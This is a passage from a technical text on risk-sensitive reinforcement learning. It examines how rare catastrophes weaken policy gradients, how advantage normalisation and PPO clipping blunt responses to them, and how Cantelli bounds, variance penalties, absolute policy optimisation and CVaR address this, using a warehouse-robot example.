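Progress would slow down even with an exact gradient. Suppose the policy takes a bad action with probability $b$, the action costs $L$ points more than the alternative, and one parameter $\theta$, the log-odds of the action, controls it. Then

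$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=-b(1-b)L,\qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial\theta}=b(1-b),$$

and small gradient steps lower $b$ at a rate proportional to $b^2(1-b)^2L$. For small $b$ this means that $1/b$ grows at a constant rate. Going from 1% to 0.1% adds 900 to $1/b$, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% adds 9,000, so each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many steps as the one before.

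Kakade and Langford found a similar slowdown in a problem with only two states. At first, the policy spent 20% of its time in the second state. As it learned to stay in the first, its visits to the second fell to about one step in 10 million, and improvement there almost stopped. They followed the exact gradient, so noise did not cause the slowdown. An engineer working from samples would have needed about 10 million steps to see the second state once.

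Rare events also cause difficulty when they do appear in the samples, because a few batches then hold nearly all the information. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) shows that this makes the variance of the policy-gradient estimate large. It proposes estimating the gradient from safety-critical events alone, assuming that ordinary driving contributes nothing on average. This helps only if someone can identify those events and collect enough of them.

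### Normalised advantages

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the returns in its group, and many implementations of PPO do the same across a batch. Suppose $N-1$ episodes have the same return and one falls short of it by $L$. The mean is $L/N$ below the ordinary return, and the standard deviation is $L\sqrt{N-1}/N$. The normalised advantage of the bad episode is therefore

$$\hat A_{\text{bad}}=\frac{-L(N-1)/N}{L\sqrt{N-1}/N}=-\sqrt{N-1}.$$

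The loss $L$ cancels, so in a group of eight the bad episode gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it lost one point or 10 million. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the general formula for groups of right and wrong answers. When $k$ of the $N$ answers are right, each wrong answer gets $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$, which gives the same result for a single failure. If the code uses the sample standard deviation, as in the derivation in *SPPO* (2026), the figure for a group of eight becomes −2.47, and $L$ still cancels. With only two responses, only the sign of the difference between their rewards matters, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes.

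If the other returns vary, with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the bad return lies $L$ below their mean, then

$$\hat A_{\text{bad}}=-\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{\sqrt{1+N\sigma_0^2/L^2}}.$$

Now the size of the loss matters, but only up to a point. With eight episodes and $\sigma_0=10$, a shortfall of 10 points gives an advantage of −0.88, a shortfall of 100 gives −2.55 and a shortfall of 10,000 gives −2.65. The extra 9,900 points hardly change the bad episode's advantage, but they greatly shrink the differences between the other seven. In a group without the catastrophe, two ordinary returns 20 points apart would have advantages that differ by 2. With it, the advantages differ by 0.006, and both returns count as good.

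The same loss of scale can inflate small differences. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a language model recommends items, and one reward is the share of people who had named the item. A group whose only success matches one person out of 40 can receive the same advantage as a group whose success matches all 40, a calculation the paper treats as a worst case. Under this scheme, training diverged on one model but worked on another with an added control on length.

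For rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the response to rare failures. With success rate $p$ and failure rate $q$, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives a total weight of $B\sqrt{pq}$ on the failures in a batch of $B$. At $q=0.001$ and $B=1{,}000$, that is 31.6, compared with about 1 if the advantages are not normalised. But this only helps when the group contains a failure. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the group's standard deviation scales the difference between right and wrong answers in each prompt's update, so a group whose answers all receive the same reward produces no update. At a failure rate of 0.001, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no failure.

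Normalisation can reverse the average direction of learning, as well as weaken the response to a catastrophe. Suppose heavier traffic raises the collision rate to 0.002 per crossing, so that crossing the loading bay returns 79.8 on average, compared with 85 for the long route. The robot chooses each route with equal probability, and a batch contains 500 trips on each. The estimated gradient for the log-odds of crossing is a quarter of the difference between the two routes' average returns in the batch. Normalisation divides this gradient by the standard deviation of the batch's returns.

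| Collisions in the batch | Probability | Gradient from raw returns | Gradient after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +3.75 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 37% | −1.30 | −0.004 |
| 2 | 18% | −6.35 | −0.014 |
| 3 | 6% | −11.40 | −0.021 |
| Average over all batches | | −1.30 | +0.18 |

A positive gradient makes crossing more likely. With raw returns, the average update correctly moves the robot away from the bay, but with normalised returns it moves the robot towards the bay. This is because a collision inflates the standard deviation of its batch, which shrinks the update that should respond to the collision. Batches without a collision have a small standard deviation, so their updates are not shrunk.

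### Clipped updates

PPO's clip rule also applies regardless of the size of a loss. With a clip range of 0.2, a bad action stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has fallen by a fifth.

If each advantage in the batch with one collision is the return minus the batch average, the collision at first outweighs the 499 ordinary crossings, and the probability of crossing falls from 50%. When it reaches 40%, which is 80% of its old value, the collision stops contributing to the gradient. The ordinary crossings still have positive advantages, which push the probability back up if it falls any further, so it stops at 40%. It would stop at the same place if the penalty for the collision were a thousand times as large. In a batch with no collision, the probability rises to 60%.

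As the robot crosses less often, fewer batches contain a collision, and more batches shift its policy back towards crossing. If the engineer took gradient steps on each batch of 1,000 trips until the clipped objective stopped rising, the robot would end up crossing on a little over 40% of trips, although the policy with the highest expected return never crosses. Actual PPO runs take a limited number of steps per batch and would not match this result exactly, but the example shows how clipping can make the frequency of bad batches matter more than the severity of the collisions in them.

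Clipping is less harmful when an action is bad every time, but training is still slow to make the action rare. Suppose each batch offers 1,000 chances to take such an action, and each batch that contains it cuts its probability by exactly 20%. Lowering the probability from 1% to 0.001% takes 31 cuts. As the action becomes rarer, most batches no longer contain it, so the 31 cuts take about 420 batches on average, with about 366 of those batches needed for the last ten cuts.

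### Forgetting a danger

A policy that has learned to avoid a danger stops producing data about it. Later updates, computed from other situations, can then change the shared parameters until the policy repeats the old mistake. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this cycle in deep Q-networks, which learn action values from a buffer of stored experience and mostly choose the action with the highest value. They argue that large negative rewards do not solve the problem, because the penalty no longer affects training once newer data have displaced the catastrophes from the buffer.

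The simplest test, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a hill. Each step moves the player slightly left or right, with some random noise, and the reward increases with height. Going too far in either direction means falling off, which ends the episode. The correct policy is to move right when the player's position is below some threshold and left when it is above. The network soon learned to avoid falling, but with continued training it ended up always moving right. On cart-pole, the balancing task, it ended up failing at a constant rate.

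Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm stores the states leading up to it in a danger buffer that it never empties. It trains the fear network on equal numbers of danger states and safe states, and subtracts a multiple of the predicted probability from the value target:

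$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s'),$$

where $F(s')$ is the predicted probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 episodes. On cart-pole, a horizon of five steps was sometimes too short, because the pole could no longer be saved by then, so the experimenters extended it to 20. Replaying stored catastrophes more often without a fear network did not help. Intrinsic fear raised the score on all three Atari games tested, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. On Seaquest, however, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher but still lost lives at about the same rate as the ordinary network.

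Lipton and colleagues prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the optimal policy enters danger states with probability at most $\epsilon$, a perfect fear penalty lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. The assumption that the optimal policy rarely enters danger states suits a game in which falling off is never worthwhile. It fails in the original warehouse, where Fast maximises expected return by crossing the bay every time. Intrinsic fear can help an agent remember a danger that it already has to avoid to maximise the objective, but a designer who wants to change the objective has to choose $\lambda$ on other grounds.

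The experiments also did not include policy-gradient methods such as PPO. PPO discards each batch after using it, so it has no stored examples of catastrophes and retains only what its parameters have learned from them. This suggests that PPO could forget catastrophes just as easily, but that is an inference from how the algorithm works.

Later systems also keep a separate memory of dangerous experience. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) divides stored experience into safe and unsafe buffers and samples the unsafe one more often, which it recommends as an effective way to reduce forgetting. Lipton and colleagues had tried replaying catastrophes without success, but the results are not directly comparable because the later system also uses a learned model of the environment and human intervention. It also penalises predicted catastrophes, and the paper notes that a larger penalty makes the policy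 more cautious but harder to train. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores unsafe states and adds a cost when the agent reaches a similar one. It mainly aims to correct a network's underestimation of future harm, which can happen without forgetting.

### The expected-utility objection

A defender of expected return can reply that most of this concerns faulty algorithms, and that a wrong reward is a simpler explanation for the two-state example. If a collision on a wet floor is worse than −10,000, the engineer should give it a lower number. If −10,000 is accurate, the update is an improvement, and the gains lost by refusing it outweigh the harm avoided.

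Decision theory strongly supports this objection. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function already includes aversion to risk, because it can fall as steeply as the person likes towards bad outcomes. One of the axioms, independence, requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Maximising CVaR can violate this axiom, because tail averages do not combine linearly when gambles are mixed.

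The theory also offers a way to set the numbers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use the continuity axiom for this purpose in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, there is some probability at which a rational person is indifferent between the middling outcome and a gamble on the other two. Suppose the engineer would be indifferent between the long route and the short one if a crossing ended in a collision once in 10,000 trips. Then

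$$85=0.9999\times100+0.0001\,x,$$

so the collision should have a return $x$ of −149,900. At the actual rate of one in 1,000, the expected return of Fast becomes −50, and maximising $J$ selects Careful.

In practice, designers seldom choose rewards this way. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and could calculate the relevant returns for nine reward functions. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. The researchers then calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would have the same expected return under each reward function. Even the lowest of these rates was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, for which real-world safety is the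 wrong standard. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the simplest safety term is a collision penalty set by hand, which scores a near miss the same as a safe trip.

Some designers deliberately keep penalties low. Knox and colleagues discuss the argument that, if the penalty is large, an agent that still drives badly may get a higher return by not driving at all, and so never learn to drive. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) limits the penalty for leaving the lane because a car punished too heavily tends to wait for the episode to run out. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the collision penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.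 The final policy would then account for the true penalty, provided that the algorithm responds to the increases.

Increasing the penalty for a collision may not help when advantages are normalised, because once one collision dominates the standard deviation, a larger penalty barely changes that collision's advantage. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related problem that occurs when designers add rewards and penalties together before normalising, where changing the weight of one penalty also changes the influence of all the other terms. Its method normalises each term separately before combining them, which made training more stable. These are faults in the algorithm, so a defender of expected return can accept all such repairs and keep the same objective.

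The sampling problem is harder to fix, because a larger penalty does not make the event more frequent. With the collision at −149,900, the standard deviation of Fast's return rises from 319 to about 4,740. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 5 points would take about 900,000 trips, up from about 4,100. In a small experiment in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), a penalty weight of 100 was too weak for the policy to learn the constraint, while a weight of 1,000 made the gradient so noisy that training became unstable. A weight of 350 worked, though these comparisons used a single random seed.

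*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) applies the argument to very rare accidents. Suppose ordinary trips return between −1 and 1, and an accident returns $-r$. If accidents have probability $p$, they lower the expected return by $pr$, so keeping them below that probability requires a penalty much larger than $1/p$. The variance of the return is then about $pr^2$. For one accident in a billion trips, even a penalty of a billion gives a variance of about a billion, and estimating the mean with a standard error of 0.1 would take some 100 billion trips. Subtracting a baseline does not help much, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

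An engineer can therefore use expected utility to choose between policies once she knows how often each one crashes, but she has to find those crash rates some other way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took safety out of the learned objective. Their learned policy chooses what the car should try to do, such as overtake or give way. A separate planner, which does not learn, turns that choice into a path and rejects any path that breaks fixed safety rules.

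## Raising a lower probability bound on the return

Taking safety out of the learned objective works only when someone can write the safety rules by hand. A smaller change is to keep the reward but have the optimiser raise a lower probability bound on the return, which is a value that the return of a single episode reaches or exceeds with at least a stated probability. The mean and variance of the return distribution are enough to calculate this bound.

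### Cantelli's inequality

Let $J$ be the mean of the return $R$ and $\sigma^2$ its variance. An inequality that the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli published in 1928 limits the probability that $R$ falls a distance $x$ or more below its mean, whatever the shape of the distribution:

$$\Pr(R\le J-x)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+x^2}\qquad(x>0).$$

The proof starts with any number $u\ge0$. Whenever the return is $J-x$ or lower, $J-R+u$ is at least $x+u$, so its square is at least $(x+u)^2$. The average of that square over all episodes is $\sigma^2+u^2$, so the probability of such a low return cannot exceed $(\sigma^2+u^2)/(x+u)^2$. Choosing $u=\sigma^2/x$ minimises this fraction and gives the inequality.

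For a bound that holds with probability $1-\alpha$, set the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solve for $x$:

$$\Pr\Big(R\ge J-\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\Big)\ge1-\alpha.$$

The bound lies 3 standard deviations below the mean for a probability of 90%, and almost 10 for 99%. If returns followed a normal distribution, 1.3 and 2.3 standard deviations would be enough. The numbers below are for Fast, the warehouse policy with a mean of 89.9 and a standard deviation of about 319.

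| Probability | Cantelli's bound | Bound for a normal distribution | True quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −868 | −319 | 100 |
| 95% | −1,302 | −435 | 100 |
| 99% | −3,086 | −653 | 100 |
| 99.9% | −10,000 | −897 | −10,000 |

The 99% bound is valid but very loose. It guarantees that at least 99% of trips return −3,086 or more, while 99.9% of them actually return 100. No formula that uses only the mean and variance could give a tighter valid bound, because a policy that returned −3,086 on one trip in 100 and 122 on the others would have the same mean and standard deviation as Fast, and the bound is exact for that policy. At 99.9%, Cantelli's bound is exact for Fast itself and equals the return from a collision, while the normal distribution gives a worst-case return about 9,100 points too high.

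A useful side effect of this looseness is that Cantelli's bound, unlike the true quantile, reflects the collision at every probability, because even a rare collision raises the variance. The bound's values are also lower bounds on CVaR, the average return over the worst episodes.

All of this assumes the true mean and variance. An engineer whose test trips contained no collision would calculate a "99% bound" of 100.

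### Penalising variance

At a fixed probability, raising Cantelli's bound means maximising $J$ minus a fixed multiple of $\sigma$. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) lists this as one of four common ways to trade the mean against the variance. The others are to maximise $J$ with an upper limit on the variance, to minimise the variance with a lower limit on $J$, and to maximise the Sharpe ratio $J/\sigma$.

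All four are much harder than maximising $J$. The variance of a total depends on how early and late rewards combine, so an algorithm cannot solve the problem one step at a time. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a small example in which a coin toss pays 0 or 1 point and the agent then chooses whether to collect one more. If the agent collects the extra point only after a toss that pays 0, its total is always 1 and the variance is 0. To do this, it has to remember the toss, even though the toss no longer affects what it can earn.

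It also throws away a point after every winning toss. An agent that always collected the extra point would end with 1 or 2. That return is never worse and is better half the time, but its variance is 0.25. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn more generally that a decision maker with an unexpectedly good start may look for losses later to keep the variance small.

They prove that finding the best mean return under a cap on the variance is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. The proof starts from the puzzle of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. They turn this puzzle into a decision process in which half of all episodes end immediately with a return of 0. In the other half, the agent goes through the list and chooses a reward of $r$ or $-r$ for each number $r$. The variance is 0 only if the chosen rewards add up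 to 0, in which case the choices solve the puzzle. When the rewards are small whole numbers, exact algorithms become practical for policies that can depend on the total reward so far. The optimisation stays hard even then for policies that depend only on the current state and time.

Some variants are easier. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) covers processes that run forever without discounting. Its algorithm replaces the unknown mean with a trial value and finds the best policy overall in finitely many steps. For the total reward of a finite episode, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reported that the literature still lacked an efficient solution method.

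Tamar and colleagues settle for a local optimum, which policy gradients can reach. Since $\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}[R^2]-J^2$, the gradient of the variance is

$$\nabla\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}\big[R^2\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\big]-2J\,\nabla J.$$

The last term multiplies two averages, and a single episode cannot give an unbiased estimate of such a product. The algorithm therefore keeps running estimates of $J$ and $\sigma^2$, and changes the policy slowly enough for these estimates to keep up. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of variance, the update weights each episode by

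$$R-\lambda(R-J)^2,$$

apart from a constant that averages out. This is the ordinary score-function gradient with a modified return.

In the earlier example, the robot that tosses a coin to choose its route has a mean return of 87.45. At $\lambda=0.0001$, the squared term adds about 10,176 points to the penalty for a collision, roughly doubling it. The modified return then averages 79.7 for the short route and 85.0 for the long one, so the average update steers the robot away from the loading bay. In a batch without a collision, however, the short route still looks better.

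Tamar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated portfolio. An investor could hold a safe asset that could be sold at any time, or lock money into a riskier one that paid more but sometimes defaulted. Maximising the mean return produced a risky policy with higher gains, while capping the variance produced a more moderate one. Maximising the Sharpe ratio produced a policy that almost never bought the risky asset. Tamar and colleagues concluded that other risk measures might be more prudent.

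*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) later extended the idea to long-run average cost with a constraint on the variance. Its policy update closely resembles the ordinary one, but the algorithm needs four separate sequences of step sizes.

### Absolute policy optimisation

The proofs for these gradient methods cover where training ends up after infinitely many steps, provided that the steps shrink at the right rates, but do not guarantee that any particular update helps. Absolute policy optimisation (APO), which Zhao and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, aims to provide the same kind of guarantee as the trust-region theorem, with a lower probability bound in place of $J$. They believe it is the first method to do so.

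APO's objective is

$$B_k(\pi)=J(\pi)-k\,\sigma^2(\pi),$$

where the constant $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $x=k\sigma^2$, Cantelli's inequality (which Zhao and colleagues cite as Selberg's) gives

$$\Pr\big(R\ge B_k(\pi)\big)\ge1-\frac{1}{k^2\sigma^2(\pi)+1}\ge1-\frac{1}{k^2\sigma^2_{\min}+1},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that any policy can have, which they assume is above zero. They call the last expression the confidence. It is a share of episodes, not a statistical confidence level.

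In the warehouse, $B_k$ ranks Careful above Fast for every $k$ above about 0.000048, so the objective itself favours the safe route unless the penalty is tiny.

The improvement guarantee needs an upper bound on the new policy's variance. Zhao and colleagues derive this bound from data on the old policy, by separately bounding the variance within start states and the variance between them.

For the variance within start states, let $v_\pi(s)$ be the variance of the return from state $s$ onward. A formula that Matthew Sobel published in 1982 relates it to the variance from the next state:

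$$v_\pi(s)=\omega_\pi(s)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[v_\pi(s')\big].$$

Here $\omega_\pi(s)$ is the variance that a single step adds, that is, the variance of $r+\gamma V_\pi(s')$. The discount factor appears squared because variance is a squared quantity. A new policy $\pi'$ can change $v$ in two ways: by changing the one-step variances, and by visiting different states. Together these changes are at most

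$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\max_s\big|\omega_{\pi'}(s)-\omega_\pi(s)\big|+\frac{2\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma^2)^2}\,D\,\max_s\omega_\pi(s),$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance between the two policies in the state where it is largest.

The first term still contains the unmeasured $\omega_{\pi'}$. Since $\omega$ equals the average squared advantage of a step, each new advantage is written in the proof as the old advantage plus a change $H$. The size of $H$ is then bounded by the same argument used for the surrogate's error in the trust-region theorem.

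The variance between start states is the average of $V_{\pi'}(s_0)^2$ minus $J(\pi')^2$. The proof puts an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second, again by limiting how much each state's value can change.

Subtracting $k$ times the two variance limits from a lower limit on $J(\pi')$ gives a function $M_i(\pi')$ that never exceeds $B_k(\pi')$. All the error terms are zero at the current policy $\pi_i$, so $M_i(\pi_i)=B_k(\pi_i)$. The policy that maximises $M_i$ therefore has a $B_k$ at least as high as the current policy's, by the same argument as in the trust-region theorem.

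One step of the published proof needs a correction. It bounds the average product of the old advantage and $H$ by the average advantage times the largest possible $H$. This can fail when the two vary together. For example, if both are +1 half the time and −1 the other half, their product averages 1, but the bound is 0 because the average advantage is 0. Using the absolute value of the advantage fixes the inequality. The corrected term is also zero when the policy does not change, so the theorem still holds.

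### How cautious the proven update is

The constants are impractically large, as they were for $J$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is about 4,950. A maximum KL of 0.02 limits $D$ to 0.1, so the possible rise in variance from visiting different states is 495 times the largest one-step variance. With $k=7$, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for a task with a largest one-step variance of 1 would be about 3,465 points, while the expected return cannot rise by more than 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

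In the proven update, the upper limit on the variance within start states is the current variance plus terms that are never negative, so it can never fall below the current variance, even if the new policy's return varies much less. If there is only one start state, the current policy also has no variance between start states to reduce, so the maximiser of $M_i$ can score at least as well as the current policy only if its expected return is at least as high.

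With one start state, the exact version of APO never gives up expected return to make returns steadier. If the robot starts with Fast, which has the highest expected return in the warehouse, it stays with Fast at every update. Careful has a far higher $B_k$, but its lower variance does not raise $M_i$. The guarantee still holds, because it requires only that $B_k$ does not fall.

### From the theorem to the program

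Zhao and colleagues note that the theoretical coefficients often lead to very small steps, and they make the same kind of changes that turned the earlier theorem into TRPO.

| Quantity | Theorem | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between policies | Penalty on the KL, including its maximum over states | Limit of 0.02 on the average KL |
| Scale of the variance terms | 1, from the start-state distribution | Tuned constant |
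| Largest change in advantage, $H$ | Calculated from the two policies | Tuned constant |
| Variance terms that depend on the state | Maximum over all states | Average over states |

The last change matters most for rare disasters. A maximum over states would reflect a large increase in variance on the wet floor no matter how rarely the robot drives there. An average multiplies that increase by the wet floor's share of the data, and the same weighting is why $J$ obscured the collisions.

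Fixing $H$ at a positive constant lets the program reward lower variance, which the exact update with one start state cannot do. In the theorem, the limit on $H$ is zero at the current policy, and the absolute value around the variance terms penalises any change in the average squared advantage, up or down. With a positive constant $H$, the expression inside the absolute value stays positive near the current policy and falls when the new policy gives more probability to actions with smaller squared advantages. The advantage here depends on the random next state, so a crossing that ends in a collision has a very large squared advantage, as would one that ended in an equally large gain.

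Zhao and colleagues compared a fixed $H$ with a calculated one on the Atari game Riverraid and on a task in which a four-legged robot pushes a ball. The two versions improved similarly at first, but the fixed one converged more consistently to a higher reward. Because they compared reward, it is unclear whether better control of variance was the reason.

Together, these changes remove the guarantee, because the program's objective is no longer a lower limit on $B_k$ and an update that raises the objective can lower $B_k$. None of the changes is unusual, and TRPO and PPO work well despite similar ones.

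### Results on games and robots

Zhao and colleagues tested APO on 62 Atari games and on 12 tasks from GUARD, a benchmark in which simulated robots move to a goal, push a ball or chase a target. They counted the games and tasks in which each algorithm scored highest in the last 100 training epochs for Atari and the last 20 for GUARD. An epoch is the period between two updates. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is an older policy-gradient method without a trust region.

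| Late in training | APO | PPO | TRPO | A2C | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, average reward | 29 | 17 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Atari, worst reward | 27 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Robots, average reward | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robots, worst reward | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The robot results are strong, with APO ahead on three-quarters of the tasks by either measure. The Atari results are less decisive. APO alone had the highest worst reward in 27 of the 62 games, more than any other algorithm but fewer than half. PPO won 20 games. If the two were equally likely to win each of those 47 games, a split at least this uneven would occur about 38% of the time. Counts of wins also don't measure how large each win was.

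APO's lead over PPO on Atari is 12 games for average reward and 7 for worst reward. If the variance penalty mainly protected the tail, one would expect a larger lead in worst reward. The results fit better with an algorithm that learns these tasks well in general and whose worst episodes improve along with the rest. Averaged over all of training, APO's lead in worst reward shrinks to 2 games (26 against PPO's 24).

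Zhao and colleagues describe "worst reward" only as the average worst reward per episode over a number of epochs. This most likely means that they took the lowest episode reward in each epoch and averaged these minimums. Each epoch had 30,000 steps and no episode was longer than 1,000, so an epoch held at least about 30 episodes. The lowest of 30 episodes is typically around the worst 3%. The counts therefore reflect ordinary bad luck reasonably well, but they are weak evidence about rare disasters.

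With 30 trips per epoch, the last 20 epochs of a run would contain 600 trips, and Fast has about a 55% chance of completing them all without a collision. In that case, its average worst reward would be 100, compared with 85 for Careful. Episode length also affects the measure, because a policy with shorter episodes runs more of them per epoch and so has more chances to produce a low minimum.

The published results cover average and worst reward, so they do not show whether $B_k$ itself rose from one update to the next.

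Zhao and colleagues tried several values of $k$ on Riverraid. A very small $k$ gave poor results, which they attribute to losing control over the lower bound. A very large $k$ made the policy too conservative, and a moderate value worked best. This evidence comes from one game, and there is no reason to expect the best value to be the same elsewhere.

On a navigation task with the four-legged robot, APO took less than 5% more time than TRPO, averaged over five random seeds, and used about the same hardware.

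A variant, proximal absolute policy optimisation (PAPO), takes several gradient steps on the same batch, as PPO does, and stops when the average KL divergence exceeds a threshold. Zhao and colleagues report that PAPO learned faster and reached higher rewards than APO and PPO on the more difficult GUARD tasks. They also tested it on two simulated humanoids and a robotic hand with 24 controls, and found the clearest gains in making a humanoid stand up and moving the fingertips to a target. PAPO needed about as much computation as PPO.

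### A higher bound with lower returns

Even if $B_k$ rises at every update, whether bad outcomes become less bad depends on the probability with which the bound holds and on how loose it is.

The probability depends on the unit of reward. With $k=3$ and a smallest possible variance of 1, at least 90% of episodes reach the bound. If the engineer divides every reward by ten, the task is the same, but the variance falls to 0.01 and the guaranteed share to 8%. $J$ is measured in points and $\sigma^2$ in squared points, so the bound lies $k\sigma$ standard deviations below the mean, which is 3 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. APO's default is $k=7$ for both Atari and the robots. Atari scores vary widely between games, so unless the training code rescales the rewards, the same $k$ gives a different degree of caution in each game.

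The guaranteed share of episodes that reach the bound can be zero. In the warehouse, for example, Careful always returns 85, so the smallest possible variance is 0 and the formula gives a guaranteed share of 0%.

Even with a fixed unit of reward, the probability at which $B_k$ is a bound changes as the policy changes. At $k\approx0.0312$, $B_k$ is a 99% bound for Fast. If training brought the standard deviation down from 319 to 10, the same formula would give a bound that Cantelli's inequality guarantees for only 9% of episodes. The guaranteed probability falls as the variance falls. The values of $B_k$ before and after an update are therefore often bounds at different probabilities, and comparing them does not show that the bound at either probability has improved.

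A large variance can also push the bound far below the lowest possible return. For Fast at $k=7$, $B_k$ is about −713,000, although no trip can return less than −10,000.

The score can even rise when every outcome gets worse. With $k=0.1$, a policy that returns 10 in 90% of episodes and 110 in the rest has a mean of 20 and a variance of 900, so its score is $20-0.1\times900=-70$. A policy that always returns 5 has a score of 5. An update from the first policy to the second raises $B_k$ by 75 points and satisfies the guarantee of monotonic improvement, even though the new policy's return is half the old policy's worst return. If the second policy's return varied by a tenth of a point, to satisfy the assumption of a positive variance, its score would barely change.

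In this example the bound of −70 holds with probability 90%, while Cantelli's inequality supports the bound of about 5 with a probability of only 0.01%. Holding the probability at 90% and maximising $J-3\sigma$ instead does not solve the problem. The first policy still scores $20-3\times30=-70$, and the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1, scores 4.7. The 90% bound is therefore almost 75 points higher for the second policy, although the return that 90% of its episodes reach is lower, at about 5 instead of 10. The first bound is 80 points too low and the second is nearly exact, so most of the apparent gain comes from a tighter bound.

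The windfall of 110 causes the problem, because it raises the variance just as a loss would. The penalty makes more sense in tasks where large deviations are nearly always bad, such as controlling a walking robot that occasionally falls over. Even in those tasks, a designer has to measure the tail to know whether it has improved.

Cantelli's inequality is more dependable as a test against a fixed threshold. If a policy's true mean and standard deviation satisfy $J-3\sigma\ge50$, at least 90% of its episodes return 50 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. When the test uses these true values, a loose bound can lead the engineer to reject a policy that meets the 90% requirement, but never to accept one that fails it. Designers of safety constraints usually have such a threshold, and later methods, including Canary and a state-wise successor to APO, apply similar bounds to costs instead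 of returns.

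## Optimising the average of the worst episodes

A variance penalty can favour a policy that always returns 5 over one that returns either 10 or 110, because the chance of 110 raises the variance. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, so high returns outside that fraction don't affect it. At $\alpha = 5\%$, CVaR is 10 for the second policy and 5 for the first, so maximising it selects the second, which always returns more. Maximising CVaR therefore targets bad luck within one environment more directly than maximising a bound built from the mean and variance. However, the calculation leaves out most of the training data, and learning can stop altogether.

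### Two ways to write CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives CVaR as the largest value of $t-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(t-R)_+]$ over all thresholds $t$, where $(t-R)_+$ is the shortfall below $t$. The best threshold is the quantile $q$. For a fixed $t$, finding the best policy is an ordinary expected-return problem in which each episode receives a reward of $-(t-R)_+$ when it ends.

In symbols, the equivalent reading of CVaR as the lowest mean that an opponent could produce by reweighting the outcomes is

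$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}[wR],\qquad 0\le w\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \mathbb{E}[w]=1,$$

where $w$ multiplies the probability of each outcome. The two formulas agree because, for any allowed $w$ and any $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[wR]=t-\mathbb{E}[w(t-R)]\;\ge\;t-\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}\big[(t-R)_+\big].$$

So every reweighted mean is at least as large as every value of the first formula. The two are equal when $t$ is the quantile and the opponent puts the largest allowed weight on every outcome below it, no weight on outcomes above it, and the remaining weight on the quantile itself.

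### The gradient

To improve CVaR in small steps, differentiate the first formula with respect to the policy's parameters. The best threshold also moves when the policy changes, but near its best value a small change in $t$ makes no difference to first order. Only the average inside the formula matters, and the argument behind the score-function gradient gives

$$\nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1_{\{R\le q\}}\,(R-q)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

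In 2015 Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor published a version that works from samples. It replaces $q$ by the quantile $\hat q$ of a batch of $N$ episodes:

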